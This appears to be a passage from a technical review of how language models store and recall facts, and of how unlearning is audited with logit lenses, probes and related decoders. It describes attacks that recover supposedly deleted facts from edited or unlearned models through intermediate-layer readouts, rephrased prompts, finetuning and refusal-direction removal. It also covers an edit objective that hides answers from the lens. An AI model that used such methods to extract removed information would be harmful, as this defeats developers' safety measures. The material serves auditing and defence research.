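The weight $m_i$ depends on the prompt, but the product $v_i\cdot u_w$ doesn't, so researchers can use the product to rank the whole vocabulary for a vector without running the model. The team sampled ten vectors from each layer of a 12-layer GPT-2 and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 highest-ranked tokens of each. For one vector, these tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Across the sampled vectors, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. Some unlearning audits later examined vectors with one recognisable theme, known as concept vectors.

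The annotators recognised no pattern in the remaining 63% of tokens. The team thinks the annotations underestimate how many concepts there are, because the task was hard and some patterns need specialist knowledge. Leaving out punctuation and common function words, only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a pattern for the sum of all the vectors that an MLP adds at once, compared with 36.7% for single vectors. So information that is readable in a single weight vector can be hard to see in the layer's output.

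In their 2023 study of recall, Geva and colleagues first located the stages without any projection. They took about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and a similar set for GPT-J, and blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens across a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which specify what is being asked about the subject, lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The last position apparently receives the question before the information about the subject.

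They did use projection to find out what the subject's vector contained by then. At each layer, they took the 50 highest-ranked tokens at the subject's last position and measured the share that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. In GPT-2, this share, which they call the attributes rate, was only 4.1% for the average of the subject's input embeddings but came close to 50% in the upper layers. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

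Some looked-up attributes are already vocabulary-aligned, like Joe Montana's "football". But the attributes rate counts only those, so it wouldn't change if a layer wrote the toy model's third coordinate. The experiment shows that early MLPs are needed for some attributes to become readable as words, and that many related words are readable by the time attention heads copy the subject's information. It can't show how many other attributes the model had looked up in a different form, or whether the readable ones had existed in such a form several layers earlier. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection is only approximate, especially in early layers. They doubt that this explains the whole rise in the rate, because the rate was low at the embeddings and kept increasing in the last layers, where the approximation is better.

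Their examples suggest that the delay can be long. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2's 48 layers included "Jr", "era" and "Architects", but nothing about hockey. By layer 35, they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". For Brett Hull, another hockey player, one of the vectors that contributed most to the MLP output at layer 4 already favoured "League", "Hockey" and "NHL". If the same happens for Messier, GPT-2 may start adding hockey-related vectors more than twenty layers before a lens on the whole residual stream shows them. These are selected examples about two different players, so they only illustrate a possibility.

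An auditor can also learn little from a high attributes rate about the particular answer they want. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, Geva and colleagues found at least one attention layer whose output, projected onto the vocabulary, ranked the model's eventual answer first. In those cases, the answer's average rank at the subject's position was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. That puts it in the top 2%, but an audit that checked only the top ten tokens would miss it at that rank. Because this is an average, the answer may have ranked much higher in some cases. The attention heads clearly did more than copy a word that was already at the top.

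Some of the attention heads also seem to store facts. Geva and colleagues projected the heads' weights onto the vocabulary to see which tokens each head links. In 30.2% of the GPT-2 cases where attention extracted the answer, they found a head that linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer among its ten strongest associations. For example, one head linked "iPod" to "Apple". Damaging such a head would remove both part of the stored association and a route to the output, so the edit is hard to classify as either deletion or suppression.

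### Answers that several components add together

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at the last position. They measured each component's direct contribution to the logits and split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from. Most of their experiments used Pythia 2.8B and a small, hand-written set of facts.

Some heads, called subject heads, take almost all of their contribution from the subject's tokens. In "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", different subject heads may raise the logits for "basketball", "NBA" or "Lakers". Relation heads take their contribution from "plays the sport of" and raise the logits for many sports, largely regardless of the athlete. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLPs at the last position mostly raised the logits for all the possible answers, and did not favour the correct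 one over the others.

The correct answer wins because it benefits from both sources. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "basketball", "NBA" and "Lakers", while the relation heads add 2 to "basketball", "football" and "tennis". If these five tokens were the whole vocabulary and all other contributions were zero, "basketball" would have a logit of 4 and the rest would have 2:

$$p(\text{basketball})=\frac{e^4}{e^4+4e^2}\approx 0.65$$

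With either group of heads alone, the probability would be only about 0.31. If unlearning removed everything the subject heads contribute, "basketball" would still tie for first place with "football" and "tennis" because of the question alone.

Subject heads offer a way around this because they raise attributes of the subject even when those attributes are irrelevant to the prompt. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one head still raised "basketball" substantially. That prompt doesn't call for a sport, so "basketball" there would be better evidence of a stored association than "basketball" after "plays the sport of".

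Chughtai and colleagues measured direct contributions, so their account describes how models turn information into words. They rely on earlier work for the claim that MLPs put that information at the subject's position.

### Neurons that matter without pointing to a word

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to find both kinds of component. They worked with GPT2-large and Llama-7B, on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. What they call a value neuron contributes directly to the answer $w$. They score its output vector $v$ by how much it raises the log probability of the answer when added to the residual stream $h$ at that point:

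$$\mathrm{Imp}(v)=\log p(w\mid h+v)-\log p(w\mid h)$$

Both probabilities come from applying the unembedding early, so this search relies on vocabulary projection. A query neuron is one that helps to activate a value neuron. Yu and Ananiadou score a query neuron, with output $m_q v_q$, by how well it matches the value neuron's input pattern $k$:

$$\text{query score}=m_q\,v_q\cdot k$$

This second formula doesn't include the unembedding, so a query neuron can be important for the answer even when its own output vector favours unrelated tokens.

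For each sentence, the researchers set the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons in the shallower MLP layers to zero. The answer's probability fell by 95% on average in both models, compared with about 1% when they zeroed 1,000 random neurons. When they projected the neurons onto the vocabulary, most of the value neurons favoured words related to the answer, such as "German", "Greek" and "Dutch" for a neuron in Llama, but only a few query neurons did. An auditor who searched the weights for vectors with recognisable tokens would have missed most of the neurons whose removal made the answer improbable.

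This doesn't mean that the query neurons store the facts, because removing 1,000 neurons chosen for their influence could disrupt any step before the answer, including the one that combines the tokens of a name. Random neurons are a weak comparison, since many probably respond very little to a given sentence. A better control would be to remove equally active neurons that feed other parts of the computation, and then check whether the model could still recall different facts about the same subject.

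Some query neurons may be specific to the subject. Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons that ranked among the top 300 for more than half of the sentences about one type of answer. In Llama, an average of 14.1% of the top value neurons met this condition, compared with 5.2% of the query neurons. Questions about countries can share value neurons that raise the probability of country names, while the query neurons that activate those value neurons vary more from one question to the next. This pattern is consistent with earlier layers holding more of what distinguishes individual facts, but differences in the wording of the questions could also produce it.

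### How far the account carries over to newer models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and the first Llama models. Reviews still give the same basic account. For example, *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes recall as an MLP lookup at the token "Jordan", after which an attention head carries the result to the last position. It presents this as an idealised case, because real models represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons.

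The main revision is to which components look up the fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled the outputs of attention or MLP layers in several model families and measured the effect on recall. In Qwen-based models, recall depended mainly on the early attention layers. The paper examines differences in architecture and in how the models split subjects into tokens as possible reasons, but leaves the cause open. An unlearning audit of a Qwen model that searched only MLP vectors could therefore miss much of what the model uses to recall facts, even if it interpreted those vectors accurately.

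Theory gives no reason to expect facts to be stored in a single place either. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that linear memories and MLPs can both store a number of associations proportional to their parameter count. Attention weights can implement linear memories, so a transformer could in principle store facts in its attention weights, its MLPs, or both.

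The circuits that extract facts may also develop separately from the facts themselves. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a plateau in training when models' recall of individual people's attributes stopped improving, but the attention circuits that later supported recall were forming. Tests of the models' outputs alone would have missed this change. The finding fits the idea that one extraction circuit serves many people's facts. If so, removing the circuit to make a model forget one person would also affect its recall of the others.

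### Do these components store knowledge or patterns of words?

Early studies of fact storage often used the term "knowledge neurons". The knowledge neuron thesis holds that MLP weights store facts much as a lookup table would, and that researchers can change a fact by editing the right entries. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticise this thesis in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. They think MLPs store "token expression patterns", which govern the words a model produces in certain contexts and often don't match any single fact or grammatical rule.

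Their first experiment applied a standard method for locating facts to English grammar. The method raises each neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the answer's probability responds. In the language model BERT, the team identified one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". By the team's measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and both kinds of neuron were concentrated in the topmost layers. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words before a noun less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together. Editing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form, so they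 don't determine the choice on their own.

This is good evidence that a neuron with a strong effect on an answer is not necessarily where the model stores the fact. It is weaker evidence about the lookup stage, because the method selects neurons by their influence on the output, and it found them near the end of the model, where both Geva's and Chughtai's groups would expect components that promote words.

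Niu and colleagues' second experiment does reach the middle layers. It tested ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the weights of one middle MLP. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it recommended a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but when the prompt said "tooth pain", the model still recommended a dentist. They also changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, but when the statement was reversed, the model still said that Rome was the capital of Italy. In larger tests, ROME succeeded on at least 96% of the original prompts but did much worse on synonyms and reversed statements.

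The toothache result is more damaging than the failure on reversed statements. If the edit had changed what the model associates with the condition, using a synonym should have made little difference. Failing on a reversed statement is weaker evidence that the edit didn't change the model's knowledge, because models trained in the ordinary way on "A is B" often don't learn "B is A" either. In Chughtai and colleagues' partial explanation, training on "A is B" strengthens a route from the tokens of A to the word B, but not one from B to A. A model could therefore learn a fact from its training data and still fail the test that Niu and colleagues applied to edits. An edit's failure also leaves open whether the original fact was stored in MLPs that the edit didn't change.

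Other researchers have continued to use the concept of knowledge neurons. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues used it to follow recall during reasoning, and they report that strengthening recall improved the models' reasoning. This supports the view that recall affects what the model does next. It doesn't answer Niu and colleagues, who accept that these neurons influence the output but dispute claims about what they contain.

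An unlearning audit doesn't need to settle all of this dispute. If someone can still get Michael Jordan's sport from the model, the developer has a problem, even if only a brittle, one-way link from his name to "basketball" remains. But the toothache case points to a risk in locating a fact by tracing the output on a single prompt, as Guo and colleagues did for one of their basketball edits. If a model reaches the same fact through different patterns for different wordings, an edit can remove the pattern used for that prompt and leave the others intact.

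## Can other decoders find facts that the vocabulary readout misses?

The logit lens compares an activation with the unembedding vectors of the answer tokens. If an early layer writes an athlete's sport along other directions, a decoder that reads those directions may still recover it. Google DeepMind's team built one such decoder from the weights of an attention head. Researchers can also train a decoder on labelled examples, derive one from the model's later layers, or insert the activation into a different prompt and have the model describe it.

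### Linear probes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a layer distinguishes basketball, baseball and football players. The auditor runs the model on several hundred names and saves the layer's vector $x$ at the last token of each. A linear probe gives each sport $k$ the probability

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot x+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot x+b_j}}$$

Training adjusts the vectors $w_k$ and the numbers $b_k$ until the correct sports get high probabilities. If each $w_k$ were the sport's unembedding vector and each $b_k$ were zero, the probe would be a logit lens limited to three tokens, apart from the rescaling step. A probe instead learns its directions from the labels. In the toy model, it would learn to use the third coordinate, which the lens can't read.

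This freedom also lets a probe fit meaningless patterns. A linear classifier with at least as many coordinates as training examples can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions with one right and one wrong answer each, which makes at most 4,000 vectors. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so perfect accuracy on those training examples would have been very little evidence that the probe had found facts in the model.

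The auditor therefore has to test the probe on athletes who were not in the training set. With new prompts about the same athletes, the probe could succeed just by recognising the vector for "Michael Jordan" and having learned that it goes with basketball. The auditor also needs a separate group of examples for choosing the layer, because picking the layer that does best on the test set would inflate the result. Gekhman and colleagues set aside about 200 questions for this.

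A probe also needs labels, and it can only choose between the classes it saw in training. That works when the answer is one of three sports, but not when it is a person's spouse, because the spouses in the test set almost never appear as answers in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues got around this by adding a candidate answer to each question and training the probe to judge whether it was correct. The method then works for any answer the auditor can supply. In an unlearning audit, the auditor can usually do this because the developer knows what the model was supposed to forget.

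### Decoders built from the model's own computation

Two older methods avoid most of this training. In the first, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated how a model gets from a subject to one of its attributes. Let $s$ be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and $F_r(s)$ the final vector that the model computes from it when the prompt asks about relation $r$, such as the instrument a musician plays. The approximation is

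$$F_r(s)\approx \beta W_r s+b_r,\qquad W_r=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F_r}{\partial s}\right]$$

They averaged the derivatives over eight examples of the relation. The vector $b_r$ covers what the prompt contributes regardless of the subject, and the constant $\beta$ corrects for $W_r$ being too small. Applying the unembedding to the result gives what they call an attribute lens, which shows the likely answers for that one relation.

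The attribute lens resembles the Jacobian lens, except that it averages only over prompts about the relation in question. That would help in the toy model when only 1% of texts trigger the extraction layer, because averaging only over prompts about sport would not dilute the connection. However, an auditor needs a separate decoder for each relation.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J. For 48% of them, the decoder matched the model's answer for most subjects. Applying the unembedding to the same subject vectors, as the logit lens does, worked much worse. But for some relations, every linear method failed. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, and none of the decoders matched its answers more than 6% of the time. A linear decoder can therefore miss facts that the model can state.

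The decoder's success also depended on the layer. For the sports relation, it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then quickly got worse, unless the answer came directly after the name. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the later layers erase the subject's attributes to make room for predicting the next word. An auditor who read only a late layer at the name could easily conclude that the model had not stored the sport.

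The attribute lens also often recovered facts that the model didn't state. GPT-J completes "The capital city of England is" with "London", but not if the prompt already contains two claims that the capital is Oslo. On 11,891 prompts with a repeated falsehood, the model's output ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. On another 11,891 prompts, which contained a falsehood followed by an instruction to repeat it exactly, the output ranked the true answer first 3% of the time and the lens 63%.

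This is direct evidence that a subject's vector can contain a fact while the output gives a different answer. However, the prompts diverted the output without changing the weights, so the lookup presumably worked as usual. An unlearned model may have lost the lookup, or its later layers may no longer provide a useful $W_r$. The vector $b_r$ can also produce false positives because it pushes every subject towards the relation's usual kind of answer, so a lens for sports will tend to show a sport for anyone.

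The second method, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), doesn't need examples of the relation. It takes an activation from one prompt and puts it into another, for instance in place of X in "The capital of X is". The model then continues the second prompt. Because the rest of the first prompt is gone, anything specific to the subject has to come from the patched activation or from what the remaining layers do with it. The logit lens is the special case in which the activation goes straight into the last layer.

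The method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues can produce free text, so nobody has to fix a list of classes beforehand. They report that it did significantly better than probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and about as well on five of the others. It could also trace how a model works out who a name refers to. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed across the layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander.

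The remaining layers complicate an audit because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn, they can add information that the activation did not contain. Suppose an activation identifies Michael Jordan but not his sport. If the auditor patches it into a model that still has the fact, before the lookup layers, those layers may retrieve the sport. Using the unlearned model for the second prompt avoids this, but its damaged layers might fail to express a sport that the activation does contain.

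### Answers that a model ranks correctly but does not produce

Gekhman and colleagues use the term hidden knowledge for the gap between what a probe can recover and what a model says. Demonstrating it requires an internal scoring method to beat every external one by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every external method, so they tested three: the probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

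Gekhman and colleagues used questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because a guess would rarely be right. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true one if it was missing. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones when the model evidently had the information.

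One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked to judge the answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.980 probability of being correct. Pairing each of the two right candidates with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. The answer probabilities ranked the right candidate higher in three pairs, the judgements in five and the probe in all eight.

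The probe did best in all twelve combinations of model and relation, and the model's own judgements always came second. For Llama, those judgements were good enough to explain most of why its gap was so small. A simple follow-up question can therefore recover some of the information missing from a model's answers, without access to its activations.

The probe ranked some correct answers first even though the model never produced them in 1,000 attempts. This is unlikely to be luck, because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by roughly 60 to 1. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%.

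Some of these successes could still come from the probe detecting something that correlates with truth. In the training data, every correct answer exactly matched a database entry, as did the true answers the team added by hand. The sampled wrong answers included odd phrases such as "BMW engines". A probe that had learned to prefer company names would therefore score better than it should. Adding other real companies as wrong answers would test for this. In the Volvo example, both right answers also repeat a word from the question.

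The main limit of this evidence about the logit lens is that Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with the model's outputs, not with a lens reading at a middle layer, which might have found some of the same answers. Their 40% average gap measures how much the outputs miss.

### How much information survives the projection?

Fedzechkina and colleagues made a much closer comparison, using models that answer questions about images. They asked whether an image contained a certain object and told the model to reply in one word. Then they trained probes to recover other properties of the image from the residual stream, the tuned lens and the final logits. They kept all questions about an image in the same data split, so no test image had appeared in training.

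The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, averaged over the classes. The first column of results is for the colour of the object in question, in computer-generated scenes. The second is for whether a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else.

| Input to the probe | Colour | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.75 |
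| Tuned lens, all spellings of "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Roughly 70 highest final logits | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The lens scores for "yes" and "no" contain a good deal of information about colour, although neither word is related to colour. Reading the scores in the usual way shows only how the model's answer developed. The colour information is spread across small differences in the scores, and extracting it requires a trained decoder.

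This is less surprising given that a real vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so the complete list of logits normally determines the rescaled vector. Most of the information loss happens later, when the auditor keeps only the ranks of a few answer tokens. A probe on the complete list of logits would have access to nearly everything that a probe on the residual stream has.

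A probe given about 70 of the final logits recovered the colour as well as one given the best layer of the residual stream. Many commercial services show users the 20 highest logits, and probes limited to those 20 still recovered many properties better than chance. An outside auditor could therefore run a weak version of such a test without access to the weights.

These properties came from the image, and in some cases also from the question, which might mention a "yellow sphere". Fedzechkina and colleagues could still predict properties that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately. None of the properties were facts that the model had stored in its weights during training. The results show how much a projection can preserve when the information is in the residual stream, but an unlearned model may never have put it there.

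### What remains after unlearning

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, applied probes to unlearned models directly. Their probes predict a label $Y$, which states whether a text belongs to the forget set. The original model's activation for that text is $B$ and the unlearned model's is $U$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much an activation reveals about the label, and for a yes-or-no label it can't exceed one bit. Goel and colleagues split it as follows:

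$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unlearned}}+I_{\text{residual}},\qquad I(Y;U)=I_{\text{new}}+I_{\text{residual}}$$

Unlearned knowledge is the information about the label that is only in the original model's activations. Residual knowledge is the information that is in both models' activations, so it survived unlearning. To estimate residual knowledge, the team trained a linear probe on each model and penalised the two probes for disagreeing. The estimate is higher when the probes predict the label better while giving the same predictions. It is a lower bound, so a high value is a warning, but a low value doesn't prove that the information has gone.

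Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU are below. Forget quality measures how closely the model's outputs match those of a retain model. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
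| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retain model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The two kinds of test can give conflicting results. On Gemma, NPO had a much better forget quality than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but about three times as much residual knowledge. The probes also score each question separately. After unlearning, the estimated probability that a question belonged to the forget set fell from 0.95 to 0.17 for one about the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but only from 0.92 to 0.85 for one about another author, Xin Lee Williams.

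The estimates are not fully consistent. If all five methods started from the same original model, $I(Y;B)$ is the same for each, and the unlearned and residual columns should have the same sum for every method. Instead the sum rises from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, and the other two model families show the same trend. The order of the methods may well be right, but the individual values are hard to take literally.

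A probe may also identify an author as part of the forget set when the model no longer stores any facts about that author. The model could lose everything about the author and still mark the name as one it should refuse to discuss, and the probe would detect that mark. The estimates could also miss facts that remain, because they use only the final layer, while the evidence on recall suggests that models keep many attributes in the middle layers, at the position of the name.

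Still, residual knowledge seems to be somewhat related to what an attacker can recover. Goel and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by finetuning them on harmless text and by removing an internal direction associated with refusal. Across all three model families, both attacks tended to succeed more often where residual knowledge was higher. The reported values for this association lie between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for an established test of whether a text was in the training data. The paper calls these values correlations in one place and regression coefficients in another, so they support only a moderate association.

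### Controls for what a probe learns

A high probe score does not by itself show that the model stores a fact. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, or it may rely on something that correlates with the right answer. Even if the information is there, the model may never use it to answer questions.

Control tasks can test the first possibility, that the probe has memorised names. Hernandez and colleagues credit the idea to John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019). An auditor could assign every athlete a random sport, train a second probe on these labels and test it on new prompts about the same athletes. If the second probe scores 90% and the real one 95%, the real probe may owe most of its accuracy to memorising names. If the second probe does badly, memorisation is unlikely to explain the real probe's accuracy. A control task can't show whether the real probe relies on a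 correlate of the sport, because the random labels are unrelated to anything else about the athlete.

Testing a probe on new athletes also prevents it from succeeding by memorising names, and makes random labels unpredictable by design. But the probe can still use correlates of an athlete's sport, which carry over to new athletes. Many baseball players come from the Dominican Republic, so a probe could learn that a Spanish name makes baseball more likely. It would then do better than chance on players the model had never encountered.

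The right baseline for probe accuracy is a retain model, which was trained without the forgotten facts. When it processes the same names, anything a probe can infer from a name alone should be available there too. If probes reach 95% on the original model and 60% on both the unlearned and retain models, the 60% is not evidence that unlearning failed, even though chance is 33%. The auditor should train a new probe for each model, since separate training runs may use different directions for the same information.

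In Goel and colleagues' audit, the retain model's value of 0.002 bits serves as this check. The original model learned about all the TOFU authors, and the forget set was simply the ones the researchers chose. Unless it was tested on new authors, a probe could have done well by learning which names were on the list. But the same names appear in the retain model's prompts, where they evidently didn't help, so a simple effect of the names or the wording is unlikely. The comparison doesn't rule out that unlearning itself marked the forgotten authors, because nobody had trained the retain model to treat them differently.

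A retain model rarely exists for facts that a model learned from its original training data. An auditor can instead compare the forgotten subjects with similar people who were absent from that data, but has to judge which people are similar enough.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. For that, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes with it. Hernandez and colleagues did this by running their decoder backwards. To turn the answer $o$ into a different answer $o'$, they added to the subject's vector

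$$\Delta s=W_r^{-1}(o'-o)$$

where $o$ and $o'$ stand for the final vectors that produce the two answers. In their illustration, the edit makes the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist instead of a trumpeter. Across the relations, how often such edits worked correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the decoder agreed with the model, once they had chosen the layer and other settings for the best edits. So where the decoder read an attribute well, the model generally relied on something close to what it read.

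An intervention of this kind can still give a misleading result in an unlearning audit. In the toy model with extraction disabled, changing the third coordinate has no effect on the output, but anyone who can repair the extraction layer or read the activations can still recover the sport.

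## What have vocabulary-based audits found in unlearned models?

A vocabulary projection is easy to add to an unlearning audit because it needs no training data, only the model's unembedding and a list of words to look for. Researchers have applied it both to an unlearned model's activations and to the weights that unlearning was supposed to change.

### "Deleted" answers at intermediate layers

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the logit lens to try to recover facts from models they had edited to remove them, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They worked mainly with GPT-J and deleted one fact at a time. They used 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, a set of short questions based on Wikipedia, all with single-token answers that the model could state before editing. In the main experiment, they used the editing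 method ROME to change the MLP in layer 6 so that the model would reply with the meaningless word "dummy". Judged by the model's output, the edits worked almost perfectly, and its accuracy on random other facts changed by only about half a percentage point.

The attack collects the $k$ highest-ranked tokens from each layer in a chosen set $L$:

$$C=\bigcup_{l\in L}\text{top-}k\big(\tilde z^{\,l}\big)$$

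The attack succeeds if the deleted answer is among the candidates in $C$, which can hold at most 20. Patil and colleagues allow several candidates because an attacker who can try 20 passwords doesn't need the right one to come first. A second version of the attack collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between neighbouring layers. Patil and colleagues designed it after noticing that a deleted answer often rose in the ranking in the middle of the model and then disappeared before the end.

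On CounterFact, the first version recovered 36.8% of the deleted answers and the second recovered 37.7%. Even with a single candidate, the second version succeeded 18% of the time. The rates were higher for MEMIT, a related editing method that spreads its changes over several layers. On zsRE, the first version recovered 88.6% of the answers after MEMIT edits. When an answer appears and then vanishes, the edited model resembles the toy model in which a late layer cancels the answer.

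Some of these hits may come from the prompt alone, so the rates should be compared with a baseline, such as the success rate of the same attack on facts that GPT-J never knew. Patil and colleagues also chose $k$ and the layers to make the attack as successful as possible, so their rates apply to a well-prepared attacker.

They then tried other training objectives for the edit and compared the lens with an attack that needs no access to activations. This attack automatically rephrases the prompt and samples 20 answers. The table gives the success rates for ROME on CounterFact.

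| What the edit trains the model to do | Lens: top tokens | Lens: changes between layers | Rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the true answer improbable | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Give a specific false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Make the true answer improbable, including on rephrased prompts | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |
| Keep the true answer out of the lens's top tokens | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
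| Make the lens's predictions as uniform as possible | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

The lens's success rate ranged from under 2% to over 99% across objectives, but rephrasing succeeded 20 to 29% of the time for all of them. The edit that taught the model a false answer was the least vulnerable to rephrasing, although the lens found the true answer almost every time. The lens may have found it because this objective only rewards the model for making the false answer likely, which can leave the true one almost as likely.

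The last row, which Patil and colleagues call the max-entropy defence, is more worrying for an auditor. The lens recovered almost none of the answers, yet rephrasing the prompt recovered more than a quarter of them. On zsRE, the same defence lowered the first lens attack's success rate to 2.9%, but rephrasing still succeeded 18.5% of the time. So in a real model, too, a lens test that finds nothing doesn't prove that the fact is absent.

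The comparison is not entirely fair, because Patil and colleagues applied the lens to the prompt used for the edit, while the answers came back on other prompts. The lens might have found the answers if they had applied it to the rephrased prompts. Auditors should therefore apply the lens to wordings that the developer didn't train on. Training on more wordings protected the model against those exact rephrasings, but not against slightly different ones.

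### A near-zero reading after multilingual unlearning

Patil and colleagues treated a hit as evidence that deletion had failed. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) treat a low lens reading as proof that deletion succeeded.

Li and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions in seven languages, then used RMU to make it unlearn high-school chemistry while keeping history and law. They ran the unlearning on English, Spanish and Portuguese questions and edited a single layer in each experiment, varying which one. They used the lens to measure the probability of the correct answer at intermediate layers. When they edited layer 9, this probability fell from 29.39% to 1.50% on the English chemistry questions. They conclude that the edit removed the knowledge from the model's internal representations and did not merely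 suppress it at the output.

The table gives their results for English.

| Model | Chemistry, accuracy | Chemistry, lens | History and law, lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 12% | 23.04% | 22.42% |
| Finetuned | 86% | 29.39% | 32.30% |
| RMU at layer 2 | 2% | 1.38% | 31.70% |
| RMU at layer 4 | 2% | 1.40% | 32.12% |
| RMU at layer 9 | 2% | 1.50% | 32.16% |
| RMU at layer 16 | 0% | 2.41% | 32.25% |
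| RMU at layer 30 | 86% | 29.42% | 32.29% |

The evidence rules out some explanations other than removal. The model did not produce the answer in readable form at the examined layers and suppress it afterwards, because the lens reading would then have stayed high. The edit also didn't make the lens useless in general, because the reading for history and law hardly changed. The effect didn't depend on the languages used for training either. In German, French, Hindi and Italian, the chemistry reading fell to about 1% and accuracy to 2% or less.

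But the edit could also have blocked the answer before it reached a form the lens can read, and the lens can't distinguish that from removal. This is especially likely with RMU, which trains the model's activations toward a random vector. A lens applied to activations near that vector will give the correct answer a low probability regardless of what the weights contain. The low reading is therefore good evidence that RMU achieved its training objective, but this doesn't establish that the fact was removed.

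The experiment also leaves much of the model intact by design. An edit to layer 9 can't affect earlier layers, so on any question the unlearned model computes exactly the same vectors before layer 9 as the finetuned model did. In Pythia, an athlete's sport was largely recoverable by layer 6. If Llama likewise computes part of a chemistry answer before layer 9, the unlearned model still computes that part. A probe on the last layer before the edit could show how much of the answer is there.

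The other edits support the same conclusion. Changing any one of layers 2, 4, 9 and 16 reduced accuracy to 2% or less, but these four layers can't each store all of the chemistry knowledge. The knowledge may be spread across them so that the model needs every part to answer, but then an edit to one layer leaves the other parts in place. The simpler explanation is that each edit interrupted a computation the answer depends on.

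The reading of 1.50% is also suspiciously low. Before finetuning, the lens gave the correct answers a probability of 23.04%. Finetuning raised this by about 6 percentage points, and unlearning then lowered it by about 28. A model that had lost only what it learned during finetuning should return to roughly 23%. As with the basketball model that scored well below chance, a result this far below the baseline suggests that the edit did more than remove facts, and that the model may no longer process chemistry questions normally.

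Finetuning raised accuracy on the same questions by 74 percentage points, but the lens reading rose very little. In all five edits, the lens and the accuracy agreed. Accuracy never collapsed while the lens reading stayed high, so these results don't show that the lens would detect suppression. Researchers could test this by deliberately suppressing the answers in a late layer of a model and applying the same lens.

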